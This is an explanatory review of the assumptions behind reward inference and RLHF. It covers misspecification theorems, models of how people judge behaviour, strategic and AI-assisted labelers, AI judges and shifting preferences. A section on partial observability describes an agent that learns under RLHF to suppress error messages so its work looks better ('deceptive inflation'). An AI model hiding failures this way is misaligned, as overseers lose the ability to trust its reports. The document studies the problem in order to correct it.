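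| Boltzmann-rational | If the person's most frequent actions are always the best ones | Only if the sole mistake is the value of $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only if the sole mistake is the value of $\alpha$ |

The optimality model performs worst because someone who always takes the best route never reveals how she would rank the others, and a single mistake contradicts the model.

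The Boltzmann-rational model meets the weaker standard even if a person's mistakes don't follow its formula, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. But people can make the same mistake most of the time. A tenant who badly wants her deposit back may put off writing to the landlord day after day. Putting it off is her most frequent action, so the analyst infers that she would rather not write.

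A wrong discount factor breaks the guarantees for all three models, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next. A wrong model of the environment, meaning a wrong belief about what each action leads to, also breaks them. Skalse and Abate find the result on discounting surprising because analysts tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

### An example with a wrong discount factor

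Someone takes a reward of 6 now over one five steps later. An analyst who assumes that the person's discount factor is $\gamma=0.95$ multiplies the later reward by $0.95^5=0.774$. The person would have waited if the result were more than 6, so the analyst concludes that the later reward is worth at most $6/0.774=7.75$. But if the person's discount factor is 0.85, the multiplier is only 0.444, and the later reward could be worth up to $6/0.444=13.5$.

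Watching her choose many times makes the analyst more confident but no more accurate. If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$ and the later reward is worth 10, she takes the 6 about 83% of the time. The analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.95, and under that assumption only a later reward of 5.7 would produce that percentage, so that becomes the estimate. An assistant that relied on it would pick the 6 for her even if both rewards were available immediately, and she would get 4 less than she could have.

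There may be no correct discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to extensive research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, so value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. Suppose a reward $r$ that is $t$ steps away is worth $r/(1+0.2t)$. Then 10 in five steps is worth 5, so a person takes 6 now instead. But 6 in 20 steps is worth 1.2 and 10 in 25 steps is worth 1.7, so she waits for the 10. No single value of $\gamma$ fits both choices, because adding 20 steps to both delays never changes which option an exponential discounter prefers.

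### How large the error can be

The 2023 theorems only cover whether the inferred reward is exactly equivalent to the true one, so an analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the true value is 0.949 fails, as does one whose assumption is far off. Skalse and Abate wrote at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would "presumably" lead to similar policies, but a year later they proved that it might not.

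*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and around 0.5 if they are largely unrelated. If the discount factor or the model of the environment is wrong by any amount, however small, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

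A simplified version of their example shows why the size of the mistake doesn't matter. An agent can go straight from the start to the end or make a detour. Suppose the reward for entering the detour rises by 950 and the reward for leaving it one step later falls by 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.95, the changes cancel, because $950-0.95\times1{,}000=0$. Someone with that discount factor behaves the same with or without the changes, so an analyst who assumes 0.95 can't tell the original and changed rewards apart. With a discount factor of 0.94, the changes add 10 to the value of the detour, which may be enough to make it the better route. If the two discount factors were closer together, a larger pair of changes would have the same effect.

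The environment theorem works similarly. An analyst believes that an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Under that belief, adding 1,000 to the reward for the first outcome and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second leaves the action's average value unchanged. If the first outcome actually has a 51% chance, the same changes raise that value by 20.

Another theorem in the same paper concerns small errors in the observed behavior, such as those from watching someone only a limited number of times. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ who values one option 0.001 above another picks it 50.025% of the time, and if she values it 0.001 below the other, she picks it 49.975% of the time. Opposite preferences can therefore produce almost identical behavior. Skalse and Abate concede that people are unlikely to be this close to indifferent about everything. Requiring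 rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help, though, because a reward can be large and still nearly the same for every option.

### How much the worst case matters

In these theorems, a model fails if there is a single bad pair of rewards, even if it works for most rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest restricting the analysis to rewards that are likely in practice. Few people gain 950 from starting a detour and lose 1,000 by finishing it, and a learning algorithm that favors simple rewards wouldn't infer that they do. In the example with the 6 and the 10, an analyst who assumes 0.95 when the truth is 0.94 infers a later reward of 9.5, a small error.

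But real mismatches may not be small. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of people's discount rates vary fairly widely. The analyst who assumed 0.95 when the truth was 0.85 ranked the two rewards in the wrong order, even though the rewards were not contrived. *Supervised Reward Inference* also cites a proof that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, arbitrarily small errors in the behavioral model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

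The 2024 paper also shows that the Boltzmann-rational model gives a nearly correct reward if the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward would. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first assumes that the person follows the analyst's model exactly, and later relaxes this to a condition like the 2024 paper's. The relaxed assumption covers people who are slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. It also covers people whose choices are more random or less random than the analyst thinks, because that difference only rescales the reward. It doesn't cover the tenant who puts off writing, because the reward that best explains her behavior is far from her real one.

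The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but experiments are needed to show how wrong a typical inference will be. In the longer of their 2024 papers, Skalse and Abate cite work by Chan and colleagues that tried many behavioral models from psychology. The wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. If that holds generally, improving a behavioral model is worthwhile even if it will never be perfect.

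Most methods assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) improves on this by inferring the preferences of someone who is still learning what to do, without assuming that she already acts nearly optimally.

### Pedestrians and drivers

The most relevant recent experiment with human data is in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). In two simulated tasks, 52 people crossed a road on foot and 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The standard method assumes that people plan over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead used a mixture of planners that add up reward over a limited number of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for drivers. The weight on each planner depends on the situation.

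| | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Actions predicted correctly, standard planning assumption | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Actions predicted correctly, limited foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Correlation between the two inferred rewards | about 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Correlation between two training runs of the same method | 0.80–0.85 | 0.83–0.88 |

The standard assumption is clearly worse at predicting what people do. But changing it affected the inferred reward barely more than retraining the same method did. This is some evidence that the severe failures described in the theorems are uncommon, at least for mistakes about how far ahead people look.

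This evidence is weak, however, because it comes from comparing two estimates. The true rewards of the pedestrians and drivers were unknown, so both estimates could be wrong in the same way. Predicting actions well doesn't show that an inferred reward is correct either. A program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted 68.9% of the pedestrians' actions and 79.4% of the drivers', more than either method that inferred one.

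### What people judge when they compare behavior

RLHF learns from comparisons, which raises the question of what people look at when they compare two stretches of behavior. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge each clip by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret, which is how far the behavior falls short of the best possible behavior. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip $c$ is

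$$\mathrm{regret}(c)=V^*(\text{start})-\big(\mathrm{return}(c)+V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the reward that a perfect agent could still collect from a given state. The two accounts predict these probabilities that someone prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

$$P_{\text{return}}=\sigma\big(\mathrm{return}(c_1)-\mathrm{return}(c_2)\big),\qquad P_{\text{regret}}=\sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(c_2)-\mathrm{regret}(c_1)\big)$$

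Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 per step and starts five steps from its destination, so $V^*(\text{start})=-5$. In the first clip, it drives two steps toward the destination, and in the second, it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The first clip ends three steps from the destination, so its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip, which seems much more realistic.

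Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The participants first learned a delivery game with known payoffs, including 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial return model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, but neither was very accurate, since guessing gives a loss of 0.69.

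The effect on the resulting policies depended on the amount of data. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. But the team had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, and without them that model's policies did worse than driving at random.

The regret model makes its own rationality assumption, that people recognize good behavior when they see it. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true where people lack expertise. For example, a labeler who knows no tenancy law can't tell how far an answer about a rental deposit falls short of the best possible answer.

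### Mistaking one for the other

According to Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, training recovers the optimal advantage rather than a reward when people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action, by the amount that action falls short of the best.

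With perfect learning, mistaking the advantage for a reward is harmless. The agent's total can never exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only by taking the best action every time. The agent also learns faster, because each step immediately shows whether the action was good.

Treating the advantage as a reward can cause problems when the estimates contain errors and the task can end at different times. Adding the same constant to every action's score doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the labels don't determine that constant. If the constant makes the total score around some loop positive, the agent can circle forever and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent heads for an ending, even when it should keep going. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, the sign of the best loop's total strongly predicted when treating the advantage as a reward would hurt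 performance. Adding examples in which nothing more happens after the task ends reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

For chatbots trained on single answers, the two accounts lead to the same algorithm. Knox and colleagues think this may help explain why RLHF works as well as it does even though it models human judgment poorly. The accounts lead to different algorithms once developers train on whole conversations or long tasks and count later rewards.

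Developers can also try to make people's choices fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to do this. Showing people the partial return or regret of each clip brought their choices close to the intended model, but this requires knowing the reward the developer is trying to learn. Training people to apply a model also worked well in the original task, but in a new task their choices no longer fit one of the models, perhaps because of fatigue. Rewording the question took the least effort, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

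This approach treats a claim about how people choose as something a developer can make true and then check. It also means that a preference label depends partly on how the developer asked for it.

### Grade

The assumption is false as a description of people, who plan only a limited distance ahead and base their judgments on more than immediate rewards. Nobody has measured how much this distorts what a deployed AI system learns about their wishes. The theorems show that the distortion can be severe, but the pedestrian and driver data suggest that it may often be mild.

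An error in one part of the assumption, the estimate of how randomly people choose, is tolerable if it is the only error, because it only rescales the reward.

Knox and colleagues' delivery game is a good template for the missing test. A developer could give people a realistic task with known payoffs, such as planning a trip on a budget with an assistant's help, and infer a reward from their choices without using the payoffs. The developer would then train one assistant on the inferred reward and another on the real payoffs, and compare the payoffs users get with each.

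## The assumption that labels are honest and informed

Someone who chooses rationally can still give a misleading label. A labeler who is also a landlord might mark down every answer that favors tenants, hoping to change what the chatbot tells them. A hurried labeler might paste both answers to the deposit question into another chatbot and copy its verdict. A conscientious one might pick Answer B because nothing on the screen shows that its legal claim is wrong. Or the developer might skip people altogether and ask an AI model with biases of its own. All four labels look the same in the dataset as an honest, informed one. (People who honestly disagree are a separate problem, which the section on single scores covers.)

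### Labelers who try to steer the result

Labelers have a reason to misreport if they care about the finished model and understand how the developer combines their labels, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze this with a standard from voting theory. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a policy she likes better by misreporting, whatever the other labelers do. For every labeler $i$,

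$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i\big(\hat\pi(D_i^*,D_{-i})\big)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[J_i\big(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i})\big)\big]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the policy the method produces from the labels, and $J_i$ is its value to labeler $i$. $D_i^*$ stands for her honest labels, $\tilde D_i$ for the labels she would give if she pretended to have other preferences, and $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's labels.

Existing methods fail this test. One of the paper's examples, adapted to the deposit question, has one labeler who cares only about brevity and another who cares only about legal detail. The first answer scores 0.5 on both, and the second scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on detail. A method that adds up the labelers' scores picks the first answer, by 1 to 0.75. But if the labeler who wants brevity pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes brevity, her reported score for the first answer drops to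 0, and the second answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. She gains 0.25, and the other labeler loses 0.5.

The damage can be much worse with a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can reduce the policy's average value to almost nothing, even when a very good policy is available. She fakes a strong preference about a feature that no one, including her, cares about.

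Standard RLHF, which pools anonymous labels, rewards labelers for exaggerating their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that when labels are noisy, exaggerating always benefits the labeler, and exaggerating more always benefits her more. A labeler whose score for A is 1 higher than her score for B would pick A about 73% of the time if she labeled honestly. If she picks it 95% of the time, her preference counts as three times as strong in the reward model. Her labels look unusually consistent, so a developer who screens for consistency would keep her.

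### The price of guaranteed honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof training method, meaning one that nobody can manipulate, can perform terribly. Their proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s. In the form they use, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

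Suppose the method always follows one labeler, who values one answer at 1 and a second at 0.99. Everyone else values the first at 0 and the second at 1. The method picks the first answer, whose average value across $k$ labelers is $1/k$, while the second answer's average is almost 1. A method that only ever chooses between two fixed answers can do just as badly, because both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

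In the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average. With 40 labelers, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, this limit is 2.5%, and collecting more labels doesn't raise it. The loss is small if labelers want mostly the same things, because following one of them also gives the others most of what they want.

The paper's method accepts slightly less honest labels to avoid this. The developer fits a separate reward to each labeler, as a weighted sum of known features such as brevity and legal detail, and then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the weights are uncertain, the developer chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across all plausible sets of weights.

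The median makes exaggeration pointless. Suppose five labelers give brevity weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The median is 3, and the labeler who gave 4 wants a higher result. If she claims 100 instead, the median stays at 3, whereas the average would rise from 3 to about 22. She can move the median only by claiming less than 3, which lowers it.

Estimation errors leave some room for manipulation. With $n$ labels per person and $d$ features, the most that labeler $i$ can gain by misreporting is proportional to

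$$\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$$

leaving out a logarithmic term. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if her comparisons say little about some of the policies that might result. Four times as many labels halve the possible gain. The policy's shortfall from the best possible one is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$, multiplied in the second term by a similar coverage factor. More labelers shrink the first term but increase the second, so a developer who doubles the number of labelers needs four times as many labels from each of them to keep the second term constant.

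These guarantees depend on conditions that chatbots don't obviously meet. The developer must know the relevant features and who gave each label. The policy must be able to combine any level of one feature with any level of another, but an answer can't be very short and cover every legal detail. The median must also be close to the average. In the Pell Grant example, the median user loses 1 point from reading about the grant, although users gain 1.2 on average, so the median method would leave the information out.

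There is little evidence about how often labelers misreport on purpose. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) quotes an anonymous contractor who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the models, and at other times chose at random. The contractor wasn't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating prompts too.

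### Labels written by a chatbot

Laziness is much better documented than sabotage. Cox found that employers had fired multiple contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI in their work. One contractor described seeing this "all the time". An internal document instructed reviewers not to use AI detection tools, which are unreliable. They looked instead for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work.

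Researchers have measured AI use among online workers in several ways. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories with their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared participants' keystrokes with the text they submitted. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. Stanford's business school describes a study that asked people whether they used AI.

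| Source | Who took part | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT weekly, with 712,930 submissions | 1% of submissions, but 68% of workers at least once |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | 928 Prolific participants in 2025 | About 9% of participants, including other kinds of outsourcing |
| Xu and Malkin | 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk in 2025 | 8% on Prolific, 84% on Mechanical Turk |
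| Stanford GSB | About 800 Prolific users | Nearly a third, for some of their survey answers |

These figures are more compatible than they look, because many workers have used AI once or twice but few use it often. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. Their 1% figure could be too low, because about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services that they couldn't observe. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly.

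The choice of platform seems to matter most. In general, chatbots still rarely complete surveys on their own, but Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports an estimate of 16% for Mechanical Turk.

These numbers all come from research studies, not from preference labeling for AI training. Clicking on A or B takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so labelers may be less tempted to have an AI do it, but AI use is also harder to detect there. About half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and Prolific's detector screens only open-ended answers.

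A chatbot's label isn't necessarily worse than a person's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, and more often than crowd workers did. But the developer believes the labels come from independent people. If ten labelers consult the same model, the developer pays ten people for labels the model would have provided for a few cents, and the model's quirks look like agreement among ten people.

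### Checking labels without an answer key

Nobody has an answer key for which of two responses people prefer. Peer prediction, a family of methods that goes back to 2005, scores labelers by comparing their labels with each other's. A labeler gets a bonus when she agrees with a peer about the same pair of responses, and a penalty when her label for one pair matches the peer's label for a different pair. The penalty removes the reward for always choosing the first response.

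Labelers can defeat the basic version by copying from a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot picks the first answer in half of all pairs. Two people who copy it agree on every pair, but their labels for two different pairs match half the time, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two honest labelers who agree on 70% of pairs each score 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, solve this by having the developer label the pairs with a chatbot too. Both the bonus and the penalty then use only pairs on which the developer's chatbot gave the same label $z$. For a choice between two answers, the score is

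$$s=\sum_z P(z)\,\Big[P(\text{match on the same pair}\mid z)-P(\text{match on different pairs}\mid z)\Big]$$

where $P(z)$ is the share of pairs that the chatbot labels $z$. Take the pairs on which it chose the first answer. The copiers always choose the first answer there, so their labels match on the same pair and on different pairs alike, and their score is 1 − 1 = 0. Suppose honest labelers choose the first answer in 65% of these pairs and still agree on 70% of them. Their labels for different pairs match 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time, so they score about 0.15. The method rewards whatever people have in common that the chatbot doesn't already supply.

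Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets of subjective labels, with five language models and simulated cheats. When the cheats and the developer used the same model, human labels shared more of this extra information than the models' labels did. Of the methods compared, this one was also the most robust on mixed crowds. But it reliably catches only people who copy or click at random on some of the questions. People who form their own judgment and then mix it with a chatbot's may get through, and the developer might need many verified answers to catch them.

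The method also treats labelers as interchangeable. An honest labeler whose tastes are the opposite of the majority's would score about −0.15 in the example, worse than the copiers. A developer who dropped low scorers would remove the people whose needs the majority's labels don't reflect.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An honest labeler who does her own work may still not see what matters. This problem is growing as AI systems run programs and search the web for users, because much of that work happens out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves results about how RLHF behaves in this situation.

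Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value, and $o$ the part that the evaluator sees. She judges $o$ by the average value of the events that could have produced it:

$$\hat G(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

where $B(s\mid o)$ is the probability she gives to $s$ after seeing $o$. She then compares two observations by the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\hat G$ as the score. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it trains the policy to maximize $\hat G$, which is how good the work looks, instead of $G$.

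In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. With numbers chosen here for illustration, suppose that half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 10, not trying is worth 0, and a failure with an error message is worth −5. A hidden failure is slightly worse, at −6, because the user doesn't find out. If the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried.

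| What the agent does | True value | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors. Hiding them continues to benefit the agent unless the evaluator believes that at least five in six empty logs result from a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, though it doesn't require any intention to deceive. The policy looks better because evaluators overestimate it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices real value so that evaluators underestimate it less. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends her weekly meeting proving how much work she did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

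They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't the best, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. How good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its difference is larger. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger than the best policy's, or its average underestimate smaller. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same judgments.

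A developer who knew what evaluators believe could sometimes correct for their beliefs. But a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer cannot learn from any number of labels how people value the two cases separately. In four tests with a simulated evaluator, standard RLHF never found the best behavior. A version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues acknowledge that one of these was by luck.

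The developer's model of those beliefs also does not have to be perfect. If the labels contain enough information, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result on discount factors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relaxes the requirement further, so that the developer needs only a model flexible enough to include the evaluator's true beliefs as one possibility. Neither paper shows how to build such a model for labelers who read thousands of lines of logs.

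The effect has also appeared in experiments. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Wen and colleagues and by Denison and colleagues in which deceptive behavior emerged from training with evaluators who had limited time or saw only part of what happened.

### AI models as judges

Increasingly, developers openly use language models to label data. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind this practice: that the models can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap.

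They object mainly to how researchers have tested whether AI judges can stand in for people, which is usually by checking whether a judge's scores correlate with human ratings. Researchers have collected human ratings inconsistently for decades, often with vague criteria, so a high correlation may only show that the judge matches a poor measurement. Chehbouni and colleagues cite Elangovan and colleagues, who show that the correlation can look artificially high when the human raters are very uncertain.

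The use of SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of news summaries, shows how loose these tests can be. Its annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated their fluency from 1 to 5, following a written definition. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that used these ratings to validate AI judges. Only one paper gave the judge the original definition, and that paper also confused a lack of fluency in writing with disfluency, a speech disorder. Another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The papers also used different scales, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100.

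AI judges also confuse criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and they often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in their instructions. A judge that mistakes Answer B's lawyerly style for legal accuracy would make the same mistake in every comparison, so collecting more labels from it wouldn't average out the error.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* answers part of this critique. Models and people agreed less on the less reliable tasks, but people also agreed less with each other, which suggests that the tasks were ambiguous rather than that the models were poor judges. This is good evidence when the task is to sort texts into categories by written rules, but weaker evidence when it is to judge chatbot answers, where people and models may both be too impressed by a confident tone.

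### How well the usual precautions work

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Most researchers who expected such answers relied on simple measures, with warnings and attention checks the most common. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

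Questions with known answers catch careless annotators but make labeling more expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers and language models had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93. The same number of examples from local students cost $69, and the students were more accurate than the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English.

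Questions with known answers don't catch people who use a chatbot, because chatbots answer them well. Xu and Malkin note that chatbots pass typical attention checks. In the keystroke study, participants who outsourced their answers outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a developer who kept only the top scorers would favor people who cheated.

Asking the same person twice is more promising. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Unreliable labelers can therefore change the result, though the study doesn't show that the new verdicts are right. Consistency checks may also catch some outsourcing, since the participants flagged in the keystroke study answered questionnaires less consistently.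 But they would miss a labeler who exaggerates the same way each time.

Developers could withhold pay from labelers who cheat if they could identify them. Researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data, including all 60 where the instructions were known to forbid AI. Paying more may not help either. AI assistance was more common in better-paid studies, though this is only a correlation. Economists have designed payment schemes that make honesty worthwhile even when nobody knows the right answer, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends considering them before training the reward model. Like peer prediction, these schemes need protection against labelers who copy answers from the same chatbot.

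Requests and technical barriers have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and none appeared to use it, compared with 4 of 50 who were not asked, but a difference that small could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste lowered the quality of the answers. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), a trial registered in May with about 3,000 participants, is testing technical barriers, moral appeals and penalties, and should give a clearer answer.

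Vetting workers is probably more effective than vetting individual answers. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, excluding the 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions would have cut the rate of assistance from 1% to 0.4%, though this would have required identifying those workers in advance.

Expert review helps when labelers lack knowledge. A tenancy lawyer would notice that Answer B is too confident, but she couldn't find an error that an agent had kept out of the log. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations by people who have all the information with many cheap ones by people who don't. Experts also need checking, and Mercor, which supplies experts for OpenAI's projects, told Cox that it removes those who are caught using AI.

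### Grade

The assumption that labelers don't misreport to steer the result is untested. In theory, one labeler who does this can cause great harm, but nobody has measured how many do it or how they have affected a released model.

The assumption that labelers do their own work is also untested for preference labels. The low rate of AI use on Prolific suggests the error there may be small. A developer who buys labels on Mechanical Turk should expect heavy AI use until a check shows otherwise.

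The assumption that evaluators see what matters is false for agents and other work that people can't check in full, so training on their judgments can reward a model for hiding failures. The assumption may well be tolerable for short answers whose facts the labeler can look up.

The assumption that an AI judge can replace a person is tolerable for sorting texts by clear written rules, where models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. The assumption is untested for deciding which chatbot answer serves a user better. A developer could test it by training one policy on an AI judge's labels and another on labels from experts with time to check the facts, then asking a second group of experts to compare the two policies' answers.

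## The assumption that preferences and data stay the same

An honest, well-informed label can be out of date when a model is trained on it two years later. RLHF and DPO normally weight all labels equally, whatever their age. Developers then expect the trained model to suit future users as well as it suited past labelers.

Three kinds of change can break this assumption. People can change their minds, for instance if tenants who once liked short answers come to expect the text of the law. The mix of users and requests can change, for example if the chatbot becomes popular in a country with different tenancy rules. The system can also change what people want, perhaps by making tenants so used to confident answers that careful ones annoy them. Collecting new labels is a good remedy for the first two kinds of change, but it can backfire with the third because the new labels will reflect the system's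 influence.

### The kidney study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. People could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. An earlier study of the same question, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), had fewer than 50 participants.

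Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from her most common answer, depending on the comparison. Two answers picked at random disagree more often. If someone departs from her usual choice 20% of the time, about 32% of such pairs disagree.

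People answered most consistently when seven features favored one patient and only one feature favored the other. They were less consistent when they weighed many features, and slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide.

Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants by how consistently they answered the repeated comparisons and by the similarity of the statistical models fitted to their separate sessions. The answers of the 153 people who were unstable on both measures were harder to predict than those of the 147 who were stable on both. A Bradley-Terry model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a small language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points.

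### Telling a change of mind from noise

The team also used the session models to separate real changes in preference from noise. If a person's answers vary but the fitted model stays the same, she seems to apply fixed priorities unevenly. If the model changes, her priorities seem to have changed. By this test, 55 people had unstable answers but stable priorities. Agreement between the models also fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

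This test can mistake noise for change. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers varies by chance, so someone who answers partly at random will also appear to change her priorities. The two measures of stability had a correlation of 0.65, as one would expect if noise affected both. The unstable group's higher error rates could also come from noise, because no model can predict random answers. Better evidence of change is that this group's errors generally rose as people answered more questions after the model's training. Constant noise wouldn't cause that rise, although growing fatigue might.

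A more direct method is to compare repeats within a session with repeats in different sessions. Suppose that a person's two answers differ 12% of the time within a session and 20% of the time between sessions. People rarely change their moral views within 20 minutes, so the 12% is probably noise, and only the excess of 8 points suggests change over time. If a preference has reversed between sessions, the same amount of noise makes the two answers differ 88% of the time. The share of reversed preferences, $c$, must therefore satisfy

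$$0.12\,(1-c)+0.88\,c=0.20$$

which gives $c\approx0.105$. About one preference in ten has reversed, half of what the raw figure of 20% suggests.

People may answer less consistently across sessions than within one because their preferences have changed lastingly, or because a bad mood affected a whole session. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by varying the time between sessions. Moods should make people about as inconsistent after two days as after two months, while a gradual change in preferences should make them less consistent as the gap grows. People may also remember and repeat their earlier answers, which can make their answers look less noisy than they are.

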